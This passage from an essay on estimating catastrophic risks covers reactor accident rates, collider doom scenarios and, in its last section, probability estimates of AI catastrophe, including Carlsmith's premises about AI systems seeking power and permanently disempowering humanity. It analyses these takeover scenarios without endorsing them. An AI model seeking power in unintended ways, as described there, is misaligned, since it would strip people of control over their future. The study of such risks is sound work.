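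The NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared reactors favourably with aircraft, dams and hurricanes, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the study's method to compare accident sequences where the data were good enough, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

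### What the accidents show about the estimate

The National Academies' *Science and Its Limits* puts the accident at Three Mile Island after about 700 reactor-years of operation by light-water reactors, the type Rasmussen's team had studied. The chance of at least one core melt by then was about 3 per cent if the true rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 30 per cent if it was one in 2,000. Exactly one melt in that time gives a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of the higher rate.

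Later experience reversed much of this. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for most of the time since the mid-1980s and now has more than 4,000 reactor-years of experience, still with one core melt in a large commercial plant. A rate of one in 20,000 would give about a 16 per cent chance of exactly one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, while a rate of one in 2,000 would give 27 per cent. The Bayes factor in favour of the higher rate is therefore less than 2. This comparison also assumes that the plants stayed the same, but operators and regulators made many changes after 1979. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its figure to reactors in the year 2000 because it expected designs to improve.

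The other two famous accidents happened outside the United States. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed a reactor of a design Rasmussen's team had not examined. At Fukushima in Japan, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off both the outside power supply and the plant's own. Three of the six reactors melted down, as *Comparison of the accident process, radioactivity release and ground contamination* describes. They were light-water reactors, so Fukushima is more relevant to the estimate than Chernobyl, though most American sites face a very different tsunami hazard.

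Because one cause melted all three Fukushima cores, there are two reasonable ways to count them. Three is the right number for estimating how often an average reactor melts, and one is the right number for estimating how often an accident begins. Three linked failures also provide less evidence about future rates than three separate accidents would. The worldwide rate depends on this choice and on how serious the damage must be to count:

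| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Any accident that damaged a core, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| A broader list of core melts | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The first two rows use the low and high ends of the range for total experience, 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, given in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). The third row uses the total from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which covers experience up to the end of 2021, and the last uses a book chapter, *General Conclusions*. Rose and Sweeting (2016) got one in 3,704, which is between the estimates in the first two rows.

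Only the first of these rates is within the range Rasmussen's team gave, and it is close to the top. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.75. The probability of three or more would be about 4 per cent, which is surprising but not decisive. The probability of ten or more in 19,000 reactor-years would be below one in ten million. The broader counts therefore rule out one in 20,000 as an average for all the reactors they include, but not as the rate for large American light-water reactors, because they include early accidents and other designs.

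A narrower count would be a fairer test, but it leaves very few accidents. This is the reference class problem again, though here the accidents have been studied in detail. The record is good evidence that the factor of 5 was too narrow when applied to the world's reactors, and against the figure of one in a million for large releases, since there have been at least two. For the plants that Rasmussen's team studied, the record is not enough to distinguish a rate of one in 20,000 from one several times higher.

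By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that core melts happen less than once per 20,000 reactor-years would require 60,000 reactor-years without one. The world's 449 reactors in 2021 would take more than 130 years to accumulate that many, and by then few reactors would be of the same design.

Defenders of the estimate have sometimes drawn on other records. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with experience from American commercial reactors, light-water reactors worldwide, and that worldwide set plus US Navy reactors, and concluded that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. The Lewis panel had put naval experience at about 2,000 reactor-years, compared with 300 from the largest commercial reactors, but considered the relevance of the naval experience questionable. Including it makes the record look much better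 but provides no more information about large power stations.

Researchers also disagree about whether reactors are getting safer. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on the database they used. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyses 174 incidents and accidents by cost and finds that those costing at least $20 million became rarer from the 1970s onwards. Their rate dropped sharply after Chernobyl, to between 0.002 and 0.003 per plant per year. These results need not conflict, because a plant can get better at avoiding costly incidents without getting equally better at avoiding core melts, which are much rarer. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost, so a fall in the number of incidents is weak evidence that the largest losses have become less likely.

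At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the world's 440 or so reactors would have more than one core-melt accident per decade on average, but there would still be a 30 per cent chance of a decade with none.

*General Conclusions* offers four possible reasons why core melts have been 10 to 100 times as frequent as typical calculations imply: bad luck, missing accident sequences, the uniqueness of each event, and poor models or settings. *The Aviation Paradox* argues that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, but that reactors are probably less reliable than official assessments imply. Both claims can be true, because a missing sequence can only add to the total probability, even if nobody knows that total. But the Lewis panel found that pessimistic assumptions elsewhere may offset the omissions. *The Aviation Paradox* also suggests that governments should study the consequences of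 a meltdown even when the calculated chance is tiny, which they can do without knowing the true probability.

### Finding and ranking weak points

Many engineers defend studies like WASH-1400 because building a fault tree makes analysts write down how a system could fail, and the tree can show which failure matters most even if the total probability is wrong. If an error makes every path to an accident look ten times less likely than it is, the ranking of the paths stays the same.

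There is some evidence that this worked. The largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactors turned out to be a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The analysis of the other reactor included an automatic pump trip, which many plants lacked in 1975. This feature cut the calculated chance of a melt after one kind of transient by a factor of 10.

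Rasmussen's team had also concluded that transients, small leaks of coolant and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. The plant lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The accident is probably the best evidence for the team's ranking of these risks, because the team had published it beforehand.

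The rankings also had gaps. WASH-1400 did not list fire as an important cause of accidents, and the Lewis panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. In 1982 the NRC published a study of how close American plants had come to serious core damage between 1969 and 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 event reports, identified 169 possible forerunners of an accident, and judged 52 significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

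The invented reactor shows how a ranking can go wrong. If the pumps fail independently, an empty tank causes 10 of the 11 failures per million demands, so an engineer would improve the tank. If a tenth of pump failures have a common cause, the pumps cause about 101 of 111 failures, and improving the tank would achieve little. An error can change the ranking when it affects some paths more than others, and ignoring common causes mostly affects the paths that depend on duplicate equipment.

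Near misses help to correct such errors because they are more common than disasters and involve whole systems, not just separate parts. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, it should happen once for every 100 times that the first two occur together. If the third failure follows more often than that, the failures are probably not independent.

This method, known generally as probabilistic risk assessment, now plays a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors. According to the NRC's own history, fault trees uncovered unexpected weaknesses, but the odds calculated from them were realistic only with enough data and engineers imaginative enough to identify the important failures. Years of further studies and plant operation revealed several important failures that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised, including leaking pump seals and hidden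 dependencies between systems. They also revealed new ways to rescue a damaged plant. In a later study of five plants, the NRC therefore advised caution about any calculated core-damage rate below one per 100,000 reactor-years.

Failures with a common cause remain difficult to model. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) presents a way to simulate how shared shocks disable equipment over time, but leaves open how to include repairs, as well as failures that appear only when someone tries to start a machine. Those startup failures matter a good deal because emergency pumps are switched off most of the time.

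## Particle colliders: when the argument is less certain than its answer

Engineers who studied reactors could at least count failed pumps and valves, but physicists had nothing comparable to count when people asked them in 1999 whether the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might destroy the Earth. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, Scientific American printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven and a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who did not find the black hole danger credible but mentioned another possible danger, particles called strangelets. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report on the risk.

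RHIC made its first gold collisions in 2000 and delivered its last colliding beams in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer, *The many lives of RHIC*, 2026). The same question came up before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### Black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay

The four physicists considered three dangers. Their revised report, published later as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), concluded that well-established physics excluded all three.

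A tiny black hole might sink into the Earth and swallow the matter around it. To make one, a collision would have to squeeze matter until gravity overwhelmed every other force. Even by a cautious estimate, gravity in a RHIC collision is only about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. A collider could cause this only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collision could make one, and the stable form of strange matter had a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

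The last danger was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggested that RHIC's collisions were far too weak to do this, but Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit.

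### Evidence from cosmic rays

Physicists therefore looked for natural collisions of the same kind. Cosmic rays are fast particles and nuclei from space, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The Earth has therefore survived about 100,000 times as many of these collisions as the LHC was planned to produce.

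Earth's survival is weaker evidence than this number suggests, partly because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits a stationary target keeps moving at close to the speed of light. At that speed, a strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, and an uncharged black hole could pass straight through the planet. A collider's beams meet head-on, so some of what they create might be slow enough to stay on Earth. There is also an observation selection effect, because anyone who checks whether their planet has survived will find that it has.

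The argument from the Moon avoids most of the selection problem, because people could have survived the Moon's destruction. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But the argument still has the problem of speed.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided it by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Assuming that strangelets cause at most half that many explosions, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make about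 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the limit was 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or one in 50 million over a planned ten-year run.

This bound also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage at RHIC but decay before any star could collect it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) listed other ways the bounds might fail, but noted that none affected the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

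### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Black holes became a more serious question for the LHC. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes. A 2003 CERN report argued that these would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to lose energy. Some theorists then questioned whether all black holes evaporate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the way physicists moved to new safety arguments as earlier ones weakened.

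In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if tiny black holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Electrical forces would stop even fast ones inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, inside the Sun. If charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed both long ago.

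Neutral black holes are harder to stop, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is much denser. A black hole trapped in either would also grow faster than one in the Earth. These stars have survived, and we could have observed their destruction, unlike the Earth's.

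Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as plausible inside the Earth and as slowly as plausible inside a star. Their result depended on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this distance was below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to live. If it was above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every distance.

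### How reassuring is one in 50 million?

Dar and colleagues concluded from their bound that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the chance of a catastrophe over that period would be 63 per cent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also multiplied the limit for ten years of running, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by the world's population of about 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven report was one in 100,000, which gives up to 60,000 expected deaths by the same calculation.

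The first version of that report described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how this might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if RHIC's chance of causing a disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore little evidence against a risk of that size. By the standard behind the rule of three, it would exclude only risks above about three in 10,000.

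These figures are upper limits, so the 120 expected deaths were not a forecast. Kent stressed that the true risk would be zero if current theory was correct. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) likewise warns that faults in the safety analyses don't imply that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. Kent objected that people had presented the limits as enough reassurance by themselves.

Jaffe and colleagues responded by removing the reassuring descriptions. They declined to say what level of risk was acceptable and based their case on theory. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That is a poor reply, because a small chance of killing everyone is surely worse than the same chance of killing one person, and expected deaths are a standard way to account for the difference.

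Kent compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. The equivalent limit for killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, before counting future generations. One objection was that this ignores the benefits of research. Another was that asteroids already pose an extinction risk of perhaps 10⁻⁹ per year, so a smaller risk should be acceptable. Kent accepted that benefits could justify some risk, but replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

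The criticism of the bounds is convincing, but Kent's alternative standard is very hard to meet, because an argument that puts a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ would itself need to be extraordinarily reliable.

### The Earth's formation date

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to find a bound that the selection effect could not distort. Other planets and very old stars are good evidence about black holes and strangelets, but not about vacuum decay. We couldn't see a bubble of new vacuum approaching at the speed of light, even if it had already destroyed other planets and stars. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead.

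Suppose vacuum decay destroys any given region of space once in τ years on average. The chance that the region survives until time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) describes how often habitable planets would form at each time without such disasters, the formation times that observers find should follow

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When disasters are frequent, the exponential factor favours early planets. For example, suppose equal numbers of planets would form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and τ is 1 billion years. The later planets would have only e⁻⁴, or about 1/55, of the weight of the earlier ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of observers would live on them.

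The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a published estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if τ were 1.1 billion years, observers would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding themselves on a planet that formed so late. This gave an upper limit of about one disaster per billion years, at 99.9 per cent confidence. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions should trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² per year.

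Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the exponential factor is wrong for most disasters, because something like a black hole can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If observers take equally long to evolve on early and late planets, both kinds must survive equally long, so frequent disasters would not favour the early ones. The factor makes sense only for something like vacuum decay, which could prevent a planet from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version, and use the formation date chiefly for vacuum decay.

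Kent also pointed out that under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters might be only ten times as frequent as those from colliders, which would raise the annual limit from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰. According to Kent, the smaller limit is justified only if the chance that the cautious assumptions are right is small compared with 10⁻¹². This seems too strict. If that chance were 1 per cent, the weighted average of the two limits would be about 2 × 10⁻¹², only double the original figure. The size of the correction depends on both how likely the preferred assumptions are to fail and how high the risk could be if they do.

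### The formula for a flawed argument

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg turned this concern into a general method. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

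P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report estimates only P(X | A). In their example, the argument looks very solid and has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. A catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, and they again use one in 1,000. The result is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The chance of a catastrophe is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. About 99.9 per cent of that chance comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report's argument, so reducing the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

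The same correction hardly matters for common events. If the reported probability is 10 per cent, adding one in a million makes a negligible difference. A possible flaw in the argument can also lower the estimate, as it does when the reported probability is close to 100 per cent. At one in a billion, though, there is far more room for error above the figure than below it.

### Theory, model and calculation

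To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model includes the positions of the asteroid and planets, and the calculations turn these into a probability of impact. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

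If the theory has one chance in 10,000 of being inadequate, and the model and calculations each have one chance in 1,000, the whole argument has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being flawed. This assumes that arithmetic errors are independent of errors in the physics.

Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the Earth's age relied on a flawed theory. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected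 metric ones.

How often this happens is difficult to measure. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals found errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11 per cent of its statistical results. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument for Dar and colleagues' strangelet bound. Even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the annual risk that Dar and colleagues calculated.

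These rates make it hard to believe that any long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a mistake. They are less useful for estimating how often a mistake changes the conclusion. Many of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, and a wrong digit in a strangelet calculation might change the bound by a factor of two without making a disaster any more plausible. The choice of reference class also matters, because a paper that many physicists have tried to refute may be more reliable than an average biomedical paper.

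The collider arguments contained more serious errors. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect, and that Tegmark and Bostrom's correction soon had to be corrected too. Each flaw left a gap in the evidence for safety, but none showed that a collider could destroy anything.

### How likely is a disaster if the argument fails?

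The value of P(X | not A) is even harder to find. With the report's figure still at one in a billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, it changes the answer enormously:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

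Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. With a world population of 6.5 billion, accepting no more than 1,000 expected deaths would mean keeping the chance of a catastrophe below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of a catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

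One possible value is the prior probability of a catastrophe. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) describes a formal version of this, in which each measurement has some chance of being bad, and if it is, the estimate falls back on the prior. Hatfield tried this method and a related one on three scientific problems. The methods roughly doubled the ordinary uncertainty, but raised the probabilities of extreme results by many orders of magnitude.

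A prior for a strangelet disaster would have to cover the four conditions it requires. Suppose someone sets the safety argument aside and gives each condition a 10 per cent chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all four is one in 10,000, and multiplying this by a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed gives one in 10 million. But all four depend on the same poorly understood behaviour of quarks. If the chance of all four were 1 per cent, the final figure would be one in 100,000.

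Falling back on the prior may also overstate the risk. An argument with many parts is unsound if any part fails, but the other parts may still rule out a disaster. For example, Giddings and Mangano's conclusion would still hold despite a mistake about neutron stars if the evidence from white dwarfs was good. P(X | not A) should therefore be an average over all the possible flaws, many of which would not affect the conclusion.

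People can easily give a figure for such a quantity without any basis. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for such a calculation. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

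RHIC's safe record is only weak evidence of how small the risk was, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run safely too.

### How independent arguments help

A second argument helps if it still holds when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining three arguments: tiny black holes should evaporate, any that did not evaporate should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or Sun, and the survival of dense stars limits the danger from any that were stable and neutral. But the arguments could all fail together if they shared a weakness, as with the reactor's pumps.

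Sometimes it is reassuring that two safety arguments depend on similar principles. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole would lose its charge through a process that relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles were wrong, black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably keep their charge as well. The Earth and Sun would then have stopped the charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both have survived, which suggests that such black holes are harmless. Multiplying the failure rates as if the arguments were independent would overlook this connection.

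Experiments can test the assumptions too. The argument from the Moon assumed that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei, and that any strangelets would have a certain range of speeds. According to Ellis and colleagues, RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, supported the comparison. The speeds of particles produced at RHIC also matched the assumed range or varied more widely. These results strengthened the case for the LHC, but came too late for the decision on whether to start RHIC. Kent had suggested that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have reduced the bounds before the full programme began.

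An argument from cosmic rays can also cover mechanisms that nobody had in mind when it was first made. Theorists later suggested that an evaporating black hole might trigger vacuum decay, so evaporation, which was supposed to make black holes harmless, could itself be a danger. *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (Mack and McNees, 2018) uses the absence of vacuum decay in the part of the universe that could have affected us to limit how often cosmic rays make such black holes. If cosmic rays cause the same collisions as a collider, physicists can compare how often those collisions occur in each case without knowing exactly how a disaster would begin. They still need to allow for the selection effect, which is strongest for vacuum decay.

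### Does every far-fetched danger become serious?

Every argument might be flawed, including the argument that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way a pencil could do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The two possibilities cancel out, so we can ignore both.

A lottery shows that a small probability estimate can hold even when the model behind it might be wrong. Suppose you hold one of 10 million tickets and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has rigged the draw. Unless you have a reason to think they rigged it for or against you, your chance of winning is still one in 10 million.

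Colliders are different because people have described specific ways that running one could destroy the Earth, and there is no equally specific way that leaving it off would. But a mechanism that someone has described may still be unlikely, and anyone can invent one for a pencil. The formula has no rule for deciding when a mechanism is plausible enough to count. That judgement goes into P(X | not A), and someone who always sets that probability at one in 1,000 will make every imaginable danger look serious.

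Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and people should accept the report's one in a billion, the estimate would be

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still about 100 times the report's figure. But this calculation assumes that their corrected estimate would be one in a million if the method is right. Someone who accepted the method and put P(X | not A) at one in a million would get about one in 500 million, only twice the report's figure.

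## AI catastrophe: no precedent and no agreed model

Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like the ones people feared in particle colliders, so physicists could check for damage. No such natural test exists for an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and researchers disagree about how such a system would behave. Even so, many publish a probability that AI will take control from people or kill them all. The figures range from well under 1 per cent by 2100 to about even odds within three years.

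Part of this spread comes from different definitions of the event. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but lose any real influence over the future. Unlike an argument for disempowerment, an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. The paper doesn't estimate a probability of extinction.

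### Estimates from analogy

One way to get a number is to ask how often something similar has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, list three comparisons that people have tried: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Here are some rough figures of this kind, with the rule of succession applied to the technologies and the human species:

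| Reference class | Rough record | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 major technologies | None ended humanity | 1 in 22 for the next one |
| 200 major technologies | None ended humanity | 1 in 202 for the next one |
| Mammal species in ordinary times | A species lasts about a million years | 1 in 10,000 per century |
| Mammal species since 1500 | About 80 of 6,000 died out | 1 in 400 per century |
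| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | At least four, all now extinct | 5 in 6, over a much longer period |

The first two rows describe the same history and differ only in how finely they divide it, which was also the problem with Ada's and Byron's earthquakes. The last row is the most alarming because it concerns our closest relatives, who shared the planet with a more successful species. But it has only four cases, and scientists still argue about how much our ancestors were to blame.

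Past contact between unequal powers gives another estimate. After 1500, European states conquered most of the societies they tried to rule, although a few, such as Japan and Siam, stayed independent. Someone who expects AI to resemble the Europeans would put the chance of humans losing control well above a half. Yet most of the conquered peoples survived and many later regained their independence, which suggests a much lower chance of extinction. Disease caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for AI.

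Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparisons like these are no evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They are mostly right, because the history of conquest starts after a stronger party with its own aims has arrived. At best, that history helps estimate the chance that people lose control if such a party appears, which is one step of a longer argument.

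### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to set out the whole argument is a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, first published in 2021. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline:

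| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
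| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The structure resembles one path through a reactor's event tree, but Carlsmith had to rely on judgement, whereas Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the reactor's parts. He gave reasons for each figure. His 20 per cent doubt about incentives, for example, came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do most of the work without any of them planning strategically. The fourth premise might fail because smaller accidents would serve as warnings. The fifth might fail because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the defeat of humanity.

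The product is sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 per cent of its value (65 to 75, 80 to 92, 40 to 46 and so on) doubles the result to 10.4 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall probability was now above 10 per cent.

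### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. With even odds at each, Trump's chance was about 2 per cent. He won. One result can't show that the estimate was wrong, but the calculation doesn't account for what each stage reveals about the candidate. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the odds at the fourth should be better than even.

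Suppose a candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being strong, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and is otherwise weak, with a 45 per cent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is still 50 per cent. A candidate who has survived three stages has a 71 per cent chance of surviving the fourth. From the start, the chance of surviving all six is 8.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent if each stage were an independent 50 per cent chance.

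Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Max Harms, a researcher there, Yudkowsky's account has three parts. People don't revise their views enough as they imagine each stage coming true. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

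Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for that reason. He also tried a version with three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6 per cent. This is a weak check, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that a short argument has its own bias, because it can hide necessary steps.

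Failing to revise may be the most serious of the three problems today. Someone who now accepts Carlsmith's first two premises and leaves the other four probabilities unchanged gets 9.9 per cent. But those four should also rise if such systems arrive in 2028 instead of 2060, because developers will have had much less time to learn how to control them and about four decades will remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

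Harms was responding to a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The blogger listed five things that could save us and gave each a probability: nobody builds superintelligent agents (10 per cent), ordinary training makes them safe (70), better methods succeed where ordinary training fails (70), a near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60), or the systems turn out unable to overpower humanity (20). The chance that all five fail is

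0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 per cent

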